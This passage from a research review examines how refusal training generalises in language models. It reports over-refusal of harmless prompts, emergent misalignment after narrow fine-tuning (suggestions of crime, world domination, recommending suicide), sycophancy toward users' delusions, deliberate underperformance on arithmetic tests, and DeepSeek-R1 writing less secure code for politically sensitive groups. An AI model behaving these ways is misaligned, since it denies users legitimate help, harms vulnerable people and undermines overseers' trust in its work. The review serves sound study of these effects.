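A further comparison limited training to the same type of channel without selecting among them. For crime, selecting channels reduced refusals of harmless prompts in all six models. The clearest drop was in Llama-3.1-8B, from 15.4% to 2.6%, with almost the same refusal rate for crime. For legal opinions, the version without selection refused fewer harmless prompts in four of the six models, though it also refused slightly fewer requests for legal opinions. Kasliwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences like these could be due to chance.

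### Spread from one kind of harm to another

The selective edits mostly spared harmless prompts, but they didn't stay within their own category. Kasliwal and colleagues gave the edited models SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 questionable requests in 44 categories. These are the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, with one column for each edit:

| Requests about | No edit | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
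|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Hate | 76 | 95 | 86 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| Health | 50 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Legal matters | 65 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sexual content | 68 | 98 | 93 | 95 | 98 | 98 |

Every edit raised refusals in every category. The crime edit made the model refuse more health requests than the health edit did, though only by one request out of ten. Overall refusals rose from 75% to between 88% and 96%, whichever category the edit targeted. The edits appear to have made the model more likely to refuse any questionable request. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect spread less to other categories, and the crime edit raised overall refusals only from 67% to 72%.

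The selected channels also overlapped. For any two categories in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% to 61% of the channels selected for either were selected for both, whereas two random selections of the same size would share about 11%. Every category used the same refusal and compliance openings, so some of the overlap may come from channels that help produce those phrases rather than from a shared way of recognising harm.

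López-Ávila and colleagues found an even broader effect. After Qwen was trained only on refusals of political manipulation, its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the same model also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless questions, so much of the drop may have come from refusing almost anything that sounded dangerous.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that weakening a model's refusals on one subject could also weaken them on others.

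Kasliwal et al. and López-Ávila et al. both started with assistants that had already learned to refuse many kinds of request, so training on one kind could have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse all of them. In a base model, which has no such tendency, refusals might spread less or in a different pattern.

### Models trained to answer only certain subjects

Some companies want a model to refuse requests on nearly all subjects. A shopping assistant, for example, doesn't need to write code. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making a model answer requests on chosen subjects and reject the rest. The rejected requests were harmless, so the tests show whether refusals can spread when danger isn't the reason for them.

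The researchers sorted existing datasets into ten categories, including summarising articles, judging whether a review is favourable, solving maths problems and answering general requests such as one for a recipe. In a typical experiment, they trained a model on 2,048 requests to accept, each paired with a proper answer, and 2,048 to reject, each paired with the reply "I cannot answer that." They then tested it on categories that appeared in neither set.

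In one pair of experiments, they trained Mistral-7B to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and writing dialogue, and to reject maths and programming. Then they reversed the two groups. The only categories left for the test of unseen requests were general requests and question answering. The table gives the share of these that the model rejected, in per cent:

| Method | Trained to accept language tasks | Trained to accept maths and programming |
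|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 28 | 52 |
| Preference training | 54 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 79 | 96 |

The system prompt told the model which subjects to accept and to reject all others. The other three methods also used this prompt in training and testing, so each method's effect is its difference from the first row. Fine-tuning made the model reject more unseen requests in one experiment and fewer in the other. The fine-tuning figures have large margins, 16 and 25 percentage points, so neither change is measured precisely.

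A plausible explanation is that models generalise from the requests they learn to answer as well as from those they learn to refuse. A request for a recipe may have more in common with the six varied language tasks than with maths and programming, so a model trained to answer the language tasks and reject only maths and programming would be more likely to answer it than a model trained to reject the language tasks. Refusals spread to subjects on which the models had seen no answers, but in both experiments fine-tuned models rejected 1% or less of new requests in the accepted categories.

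The variety of the rejected requests mattered for the same reason. Yunis and colleagues trained models to accept only requests to classify opinions, and gradually added more kinds of task to the rejected set. Fine-tuning worked poorly when that set had only one or a few kinds of task, and much better as the variety grew. A model trained to reject only summaries can learn to reject a request because it asks for a summary. When the rejected set has many different tasks, a simpler rule is to reject everything except the accepted task, which also covers requests the model has never seen. The number of examples mattered much less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128.

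Preference training spread refusals more widely than fine-tuning did in both experiments. The researchers marked the stock refusal as better than the real answer for requests the model was meant to refuse, and as worse for requests it was meant to answer. This taught the model what to avoid as well as what to write, which may be why the refusals spread further.

Circuit Breakers rejected the most requests that were not in its training data. The method changes the model's internal activity on unwanted requests until that activity no longer resembles the original, which disrupts the answer. It worked better than fine-tuning when the rejected requests had little variety. Its output on a rejected request may be broken text rather than a refusal, so its high figures are weaker evidence about how far a learned refusal sentence spreads.

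These experiments show that refusals can reach harmless and unrelated requests even when the training includes many answers, but not that ordinary refusal training has this effect. Yunis and colleagues wanted the refusals to spread, told the model in its system prompt to reject everything else, and made half of the examples refusals. Developers of general assistants use a much smaller share of refusals and include answers on a very wide range of subjects, so few subjects should lack an example of an answer.

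### Sensitive subjects in the background

A sensitive subject can also affect an unrelated task when both appear in the same conversation. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that one of Anthropic's previous assistants could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable request. A language model's input includes the earlier conversation, so the request and the evasive reply were still there when the user moved on to something else. This was an observation about one assistant, without a controlled comparison.

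*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the security company CrowdStrike, tested for a less visible effect. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025, 50 programming tasks such as handling payments or storing data. They varied only the system prompt's description of who or what the code was for, such as a financial institution, a healthcare provider, or an industrial control system based in Tibet. The description had no bearing on the task.

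CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no description. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and compared with those scores, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran the full model directly, so no outside filter could have affected the results.

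R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no description, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the figures give 43%. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models nearly always complied. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes with pieces of code, but the final answer was only a stock refusal.

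The size of the effect on security is uncertain. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 more vulnerable answers than the baseline. If the answers were independent, the difference of 8 percentage points would be a little over twice its standard error. Among 120 comparisons, several would differ that much by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it allowed for this. Chance is a less likely explanation because the strongest effects involved subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, but repeating the study with only those subjects would provide better evidence.

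CrowdStrike suggests that political training caused the effect. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow them could have taught it to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. The poor code would then be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups.

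The study can't test this explanation, because CrowdStrike had no information about R1's training and no version of R1 without the political training. R1 could have picked up the associations in pretraining, for example from articles that mention Tibet or the Uyghurs together with hacking. Unusual details in a system prompt might also worsen a model's code, whether or not they are political. Even if political training was the cause, it could have included approved answers as well as refusals, and the study can't separate their effects. The 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong makes it likely that R1's training included refusals, but it doesn't make it likely that they made R1's code less secure.

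### How strong the evidence is for unrelated tasks

There is good evidence that refusals learned on one kind of harm spread to other kinds. This happened in all six of Kasliwal and colleagues' models and in Qwen3-8B, when tested on requests from outside the training data. There is much less direct evidence on unrelated tasks, and those results depend heavily on the mix of training data.

After Kasliwal and colleagues' selective edits to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, stayed within 1.5 points of the original, and scores on school maths problems stayed within 2.5. The largest loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of an answer. Llama's score fell from 73.9% to 65.4% after the edit for sexual content, and to 68.9% after the edits for health and legal opinions. Those three edits also caused the most refusals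 of harmless prompts in Llama, so it may have lost some of the points by refusing IFEval prompts. But Gemma's score hardly changed, even after a legal edit that made it refuse 11% of harmless prompts.

Similarly, safety training did not make Bianchi and colleagues' models worse at answering ordinary instructions. But Lu and colleagues measured a rise in refusal probability on the hurricane question, which suggests that there may still be an effect too small to change most answers.

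Kasliwal and colleagues trained only on refusals, and Yunis and colleagues' models had an instruction to reject other subjects, so neither experiment shows how often a normally trained assistant refuses an unrelated task because of what it learned to refuse elsewhere. A more direct test would add refusals of a single category to a large and varied set of ordinary answers, then measure how often the trained model refuses tasks such as summarising a contract or debugging a program.

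## Can a narrow rule change a model's general character?

Training a model on a narrow set of examples can change its answers on subjects the examples don't cover. Researchers have shown this with insecure code, wrong advice about car repairs and one-sided answers about economics. There is less evidence about refusals, and the closest experiments taught the models moral views as well as refusals.

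### The character hypothesis

A base model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, so it can imitate a judge, an internet troll or a patient nurse. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this view, training a model to give a particular answer to a request makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer. This affects other subjects too, because a character's traits aren't limited to one subject. In one example they give, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, which was the number in the late nineteenth century.

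The idea resembles Bayes' rule. A character's weight after training is proportional to its weight before training times the probability that the character would give the training answers. Training on an answer that almost any assistant would give therefore has little effect on the model's character, while training on a surprising answer can have a large effect.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models, says that training Claude on "even quite narrow behavior" often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn from this rule that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the needs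 of the person it is talking to. A model with that trait might also add needless disclaimers to advice about tax or cooking.

Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and cites no experiment. The company has seen the results of many training runs, so its view deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check it. The example also describes a risk that Anthropic doesn't report having observed.

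A simpler explanation is that models learn repeated patterns of words and use them in too many places, as Kim and Kim's models did with stock refusal statements. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that involves no refusals and can be explained without a change of character. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit.

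If a model trained to refuse some requests only copies patterns, it should begin more replies with "I'm sorry, but I can't", mainly when a request resembles the training examples. If it takes on a character, it should also behave in ways that the training answers never showed, and these behaviours should be consistent with one another. Answers that contain no refusal should change too, for example by showing more moral disapproval or less warmth.

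### From moral beliefs to refusals

In *Ethics-Based Refusals Without Ethics-Based Refusal Training*, 1a3orn (2025) tested whether a model trained only to state moral beliefs would also refuse requests that conflict with them. 1a3orn chose Catholic teaching because a base model's pretraining data may already include many conversations in which chatbots refuse to help with bombs or murder, and the model could have learned those refusals there. Few chatbots refuse to defend contraception, so pretraining is a less likely source of that refusal.

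The main experiment fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter base model from the French company Mistral on 6,000 examples:

- 45% were questions on subjects such as maths and geography, with ordinary answers
- 45% were questions about faith, morals and related matters, answered in the voice of a believing Catholic
- 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, for example because the question was gibberish or needed live information

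None of the Catholic answers refused a request. 1a3orn also read the refusals to make sure none appealed to harm or to right and wrong.

The trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that a Catholic might object to, such as a request for arguments in favour of abortion. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. When 1a3orn left out the non-moral refusals and split the data evenly between ordinary and Catholic answers, the model refused 17% of the sensitive requests and deflected another 17%. The beliefs alone had a fairly small effect, and the model was much more likely to act on them when its training data also included examples of refusing.

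1a3orn counted refusals but not the reasons for them, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model gave a moral reason. The published examples suggest that the moral refusals came partly from copying and partly from the model's character. One training refusal uses the phrase "obeying the command would require" to explain that the task needs live information. Several of the model's moral refusals use the same phrase, but to object that the task would mean, for example, promoting an evil act. The model seems to have copied the form of its refusals from one part of the data and taken the moral objections from another.

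A few effects appeared in answers on unrelated subjects. When asked how to persuade a friend to stop playing online games, the model refused on the grounds that this would require deceiving or manipulating the friend. It suggested encouraging the friend to take up prayer or charity.

Pretraining data contains many examples of Catholics refusing to do things, so 1a3orn repeated the experiment with an invented religion. Its followers, Gramenists, worship a god of grass and reject monoculture, including single-grain bread and single-species lawns. After training on about 12,000 examples in the same proportions, the model refused about 60% of requests that conflicted with the religion. When it refused to explain how to plant a monoculture lawn, for instance, its stated reason was that the answer would be "harmful or misleading", a standard chatbot reason and not a Gramenist one. 1a3orn also tested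 requests to explain why Gramenism is dumb, which an assistant might refuse simply to avoid insulting a religion.

A useful control would have been a model trained on the ordinary answers and non-moral refusals, without the religious answers. It would have shown how often training on those refusals alone leads a model to refuse the sensitive requests. The low refusal rate on unrelated requests suggests that the refusals alone don't explain the result, but those requests were probably less contentious than the ones about abortion. 1a3orn also had doubts about the language model that judged the answers, and called all the results preliminary.

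The experiment shows that a model's stated beliefs can affect what it refuses, but not that refusals can change its beliefs or character. 1a3orn also thinks this kind of generalisation is unlikely when developers aren't trying to teach a coherent worldview. In commercial models, refusals reflect a mixture of corporate policy, safety concerns and ethics, and 1a3orn thinks many of them are learned by rote.

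### From narrow safety training to stated ethics

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, came closer to testing whether refusals change a model's character. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B on Alpaca to produce an assistant with almost no safety training, which gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then trained copies of this assistant on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. In each narrow version, the safety examples covered only one topic, either harassment or illegal acts.

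Another model wrote the safety answers by criticising and revising unsafe ones according to one of four sets of principles. These were based on consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following moral duties), virtue ethics, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. In one example, a user asks whether morning or night is better for stealing from a shop, and the revised answer is a refusal that calls stealing illegal and unwise.

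Every narrow version became safer across many kinds of harmful request. Even the least improved gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the starting model. Versions whose training data excluded weapons and misinformation also became safer on those topics. Kasliwal and colleagues had found a similar spread between kinds of harm, but in assistants that already refused many requests. Del Pinal and colleagues' result shows that the spread doesn't depend on an existing tendency to refuse.

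The researchers also showed each model 360 statements about ethics and asked whether it would say each one. One such statement was that it has a duty to follow certain moral rules whatever the consequences. Training on consequentialist answers made the models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about duty. Training on deontological answers had the opposite effect. The narrow versions showed the same differences, though less sharply for the consequentialist ones. The harmful requests were the same for all four sets of principles, so the differences came from the answers.

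A few hundred answers about harassment changed what a model said about ethics in general, which fits the character hypothesis. Copying could explain part of the change, since a model trained on answers that mention duties might agree with other sentences that mention duties. The effect also depended on the moral reasoning in the answers. A consequentialist and a deontologist could both give a plain "I can't help with that", so that refusal couldn't have taught the model either view.

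The model trained on the subordinate principles, with a wide range of safety examples, hedged so much that the researchers had trouble measuring its views. This suggests that the principles behind a set of safety answers can affect how directly a model responds.

### Models trained not to refuse

If refusing is part of an assistant's character, training it not to refuse should change other traits too. Developers train models this way, calling them helpful-only models, to test for dangerous capabilities that refusals might hide in an ordinary assistant. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from a research programme linked to Anthropic, examined helpful-only versions of three Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

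Some of the helpful-only models had become harmful in ways beyond answering harmful requests. One Qwen version, Jinx, suggested dangerous or criminal acts in reply to ordinary questions and sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Most of the models were also sycophantic, supporting users who expressed delusions. OpenAI reported a similar problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where a helpful-only version of GPT-4o recommended suicide to users who hadn't asked about it.

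Other results suggest that the models' characters had changed only partly. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. It and Jinx often expressed regret when users questioned them about a harmful answer they had just given. Most of the models also kept answering harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model with a consistent helpful-only character would follow that instruction and wouldn't express regret about its answers. These models seem to have learned a new habit that conflicted with the rest of their character.

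The researchers also trained their own helpful-only models and found many of the same problems in them. Training on the same amount of harmless data didn't make models broadly harmful, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause.

Teaching the models a coherent character reduced several of the problems. The researchers wrote a description of a helpful-only assistant and trained models on questions and answers about it. They also trained some versions on documents based on the description. These models gave fewer harmful answers to ordinary questions, expressed less regret and were better at following an instruction to refuse, but they still often supported delusions. The versions trained on documents also sometimes did badly on purpose in arithmetic tests when a good score would interfere with a goal they had been given.

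This method's success supports the character hypothesis, but less strongly than it first appears. The researchers had to specify particular behaviours, such as obeying an instruction to refuse, because these didn't follow from a general description. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from teaching those behaviours directly.

The study also found that some base models often refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on only harmless maths conversations. Refusing can therefore be part of the assistant character that a model learns in pretraining. An experiment that starts from a base model still needs a control, because the model may refuse some requests before it is fine-tuned on any refusals.

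### Bad code, bad advice and partisan economics

The best-known evidence that narrow training can have broad effects comes from a 2025 study of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of these answers were about killing people or taking over the world. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers.

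The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected for interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. The misaligned answers usually appeared after the models had learned most of the training task, which was writing insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided these answers while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

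OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct answers did not have this effect.

OpenAI then looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that became stronger after the bad training. In pretraining text, one was most active when the model processed quotes from morally questionable people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening this pattern in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is better evidence for the character hypothesis than behaviour alone, because the pattern represents a type of speaker and changing it changes the answers. The effect was also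 easy to reverse, since training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its measured misalignment to zero.

Training data doesn't have to contain wrong answers to have broad effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with factually defensible answers. One version had right-leaning answers, another left-leaning ones and a third balanced ones. The researchers then asked about other subjects and had a language model score the political lean of each answer. For each question, they measured the shift as

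Δ = s̄(fine-tuned) − s̄(original)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. A positive Δ is a move to the left and a negative Δ is a move to the right. The table gives the average shift on subjects outside the training data.

| Training data | Number of examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 |
| Practical business questions, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 |
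| Practical business questions, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |

Training on the economics answers changed the model's views on criminal justice and the environment, and its tastes in food and holidays. Its answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. A multiple-choice version that needed no judge showed a similar pattern, but the model's answers to an existing survey of political opinions changed only slightly. The effect was also weaker in Google's Gemma-3 12B, at +0.09 for the left-leaning data and −0.04 for the right-leaning data.

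Some of these results look like word association. The right-leaning models also preferred turning right at a fork in the road and stirring clockwise, which have nothing to do with conservative views. But word association is a poor explanation for another experiment, in which Graham and colleagues trained a model on accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model's average score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Because the training answers were accurate, the model must have picked up a more credulous attitude from their style.

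### Why refusals may have different effects

These results may not apply to refusals. Insecure code and partisan answers are unusual for an assistant, so they are strong evidence of the kind of character that would write them. Almost any decent assistant would refuse to help with a burglary. If the character hypothesis is right, training on that refusal should have little effect on a model's character, just as training on secure code or correct advice didn't make models harmful.

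Refusing a harmless request is more unusual. An assistant that won't explain how to inflate a balloon seems timid or self-protective, so training on such refusals should change a model's character more. Anthropic's example also depends on following a rule when that doesn't help the person. Some training sets, including Bianchi and colleagues', do contain false refusals. Comparing models trained on correct refusals with models trained on false ones would test this prediction, but none of these studies did so.

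The style of a refusal may also matter. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style, the political shift shrank. A short refusal in an assistant's normal voice may likewise have less effect than one that lectures the user.

Refusals are also usually mixed with many ordinary answers. Mixing the economics data with an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the shift to the left. The shift to the right remained statistically significant in only two of ten subject areas. But a small share of refusals can still matter, as it did in 1a3orn's experiment.

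Few of these studies measured the traits that people most often associate with an over-cautious assistant, such as coldness or a lack of humour. The study of helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse, did test warmth. In that test, they were colder than ordinary assistants. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked an unrelated question, ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy before or after answering, while many helpful-only models just answered the question.

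## What happens inside the model when a refusal spreads?

In the models researchers have examined, refusals of many kinds of harmful request share much of their internal activity. This could explain why training a model to refuse one kind makes it refuse others. When a model wrongly refuses a harmless request, the internal activity is partly different and seems to depend more on the task. Researchers have mostly examined models after training, so they can suggest how refusals spread but have seldom observed it happening.

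### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B each list has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

To find a direction in this space, researchers take two groups of prompts, average each group's activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. If μ is a group's average, the direction for refusals of harmful requests is

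r = μ(refused harmful) − μ(answered harmless)

and the direction for false refusals is

v = μ(refused harmless) − μ(answered harmless)

Suppose that a model had only two activations, and that the averages were (1, 2) for answered harmless prompts, (5, 5) for refused harmful ones and (3, 1) for refused harmless ones. Then r = (4, 3) and v = (2, −1). The cosine measures how closely the two directions agree:

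cos(r, v) = (r · v) / (|r| |v|) = (4 × 2 − 3 × 1) / (5 × 2.24) ≈ 0.45

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. Squaring the cosine gives the share of v's squared length that lies along r, which is only 20% here.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05, so even modest values can be meaningful. But real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, which makes higher values more likely by chance. The formulas for r and v also subtract the same average, so any error in that average tends to make the two directions look more alike.

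### Why a shared direction could spread refusals

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusals of many kinds of harmful request depend on a largely shared direction.

A simplified model shows why this matters for training. Suppose that a model refuses a prompt when the score s = w · h + b is above zero. Here h is the prompt's activations, measured from the average answered prompt, w is the direction that the model uses to decide on refusals, and b is a constant. Training the model to refuse a prompt with activations h₁ moves w a small step towards h₁. If η is the size of the step, this changes the score of another prompt, h₂, by

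Δs = η (h₁ · h₂)

If a burglary request has activations (4, 3) and η is 0.1, the request's score rises by 2.5. The score of a balloon question at (2, −1) rises by 0.5. The score of a hurricane question at (−3, 4) doesn't change, because its activations are at right angles to the burglary request's. In this model, refusals spread most to prompts whose activations resemble those of the training prompts.

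Training on refusals also raises b, which makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt, unless ordinary answers in the training data lower b again. Kasliwal and colleagues trained only on refusals. A real model adjusts billions of parameters across many layers, so this account of b is only an illustration.

### How much different refusals have in common

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a refusal direction for each of several categories of harmful request. In Qwen2-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the directions for the other categories. This supports the idea that the categories largely share one direction.

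*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found lower similarity across 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, of incomplete questions, and of requests that treated the model as a human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between different kinds were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated estimates for the same kind had cosine similarities above 0.95, so noise doesn't explain the differences.

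Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects. When Joad and colleagues added any one of them to Gemma's activations, the model refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless test prompts, up from 50%. Refusal rates that high could hide differences between the directions, but weaker settings in a Llama model also gave broadly similar rates. The choice of direction had more effect on the wording of the responses. For example, directions from requests for professional advice produced disclaimers, while directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

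Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance have similar directions inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had an unanswerable request (such as one about an invented person), an unsafe request, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

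Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. A classifier trained to tell unsafe requests from their safe versions could also tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the questions did much less well on the requests, with 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Safety refusals may therefore contain more of what the two kinds of refusal have in common.

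How similar two refusal directions appear can depend on the layer where researchers compare them. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, while the direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language, had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English direction. But this comparison used layer 30, and the refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest at around layers 35 to 40, so the low cosine doesn't prove that refusals in Bashkir and English have nothing in common.

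The models' parameters provide similar evidence. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found parameters that mattered for several types of harm. Disturbing them made models refuse harmless questions about financial advice more often.

### False refusals depend on the task

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined false refusals by Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, translating it, decrypting it, rephrasing it, and answering questions from supplied documents. Some of the texts were sensitive. If the model refused to judge the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", the paper counted this as a false refusal, because the task itself was harmless. It counted refusing to rephrase a harmful text as correct, because the new version could be harmful too.

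In the middle layers, the activations formed clusters by task. Falsely refused prompts lay within the cluster for their own task, near the prompts that the model had answered rather than the harmful requests it had refused. The researchers measured how well the groups were separated with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores for better separation. The score was 0.45 between tasks, but only 0.17 between refused and answered prompts within a task.

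At layer 17, the average direction for false refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. The researchers also needed more independent directions to account for 80% of the variation in activations for false refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

Some of these differences may come from the prompts. A classifier could distinguish false refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues caution that this may reflect wording, since the two groups came from different datasets. Each task also had its own instruction template, which would make the tasks easier to tell apart. The sample included only 48 false refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, so this experiment's evidence that the direction varies between tasks comes from just those two.

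In a larger version with 12 tasks, the results varied by model. In Llama, one direction captured 80% of the harmful-refusal directions for the different tasks, but only 47% of the false-refusal directions. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (79% and 75%) and Gemma-3-4B (74% and 67%). Maskey and colleagues consider their finding about false refusals established for Llama and weaker in the other models.

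The cosine between false and harmful refusals also varied greatly:

| Study | Model | Prompts | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | five tasks | 0.41 |
| Maskey and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | twelve tasks | 0.67 |
| Maskey and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | twelve tasks | 0.90 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | large general collection | 0.10 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | harmful refusals from XSTest, false refusals from the general collection | 0.39 |

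Noise is unlikely to explain the value of 0.10, because two separate estimates of the false-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.77 with each other. The studies used different prompts, layers and models, any of which could have affected the result, so the value of 0.41 describes one model on one set of prompts.

The task also affects how often the model refuses. In the larger experiment, Llama wrongly refused 37% of harmless translation prompts and 24% of requests for keywords, but less than 2% of requests to shuffle the words or label the parts of speech. We would not expect such large differences if refusal depended on a single direction that responded only to the sensitive text. The models tested by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues likewise refused to rate offensiveness far more often than they refused inference problems.

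### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could refuse a harmless question because it misclassifies the question as harmful, or because something else about the question triggers a refusal. To tell these causes apart, Zhao and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text that the software adds before the model replies.

In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the end of the request separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether or not the model refused them. Activations just before the reply mainly separated refused prompts from answered ones. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction just before the reply had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

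Zhao and colleagues then used the activations at the end of the request to classify XSTest questions that the models had wrongly refused. The activations resembled those for harmless prompts for 100% of these questions in Llama 2, 92% in Qwen2 and 79% in Llama 3. This supports Röttger and colleagues' view that superficial features, such as the word "kill", can trigger refusals. However, some of the harmless prompts used for comparison also came from XSTest, so a similar style could have made the refused questions look more harmless.

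To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. The refusal direction may make negative replies, including "No", more likely without affecting how the model assesses the request.

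The harmfulness directions differed more between categories than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often acts on the shared refusal activity, which may be why training in one area affects others, but they did not test this.

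*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also found separate signals for harm and refusal. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of seven kinds of harm, the researchers selected the 20 features that most affected refusals. Seven of these features were the same for every kind of harm in Gemma-2-2B, and ten were the same in Llama-3.1-8B. Changing the harm features changed the refusal features much more than changing random features did, so recognising harm seems to be one cause of refusing.

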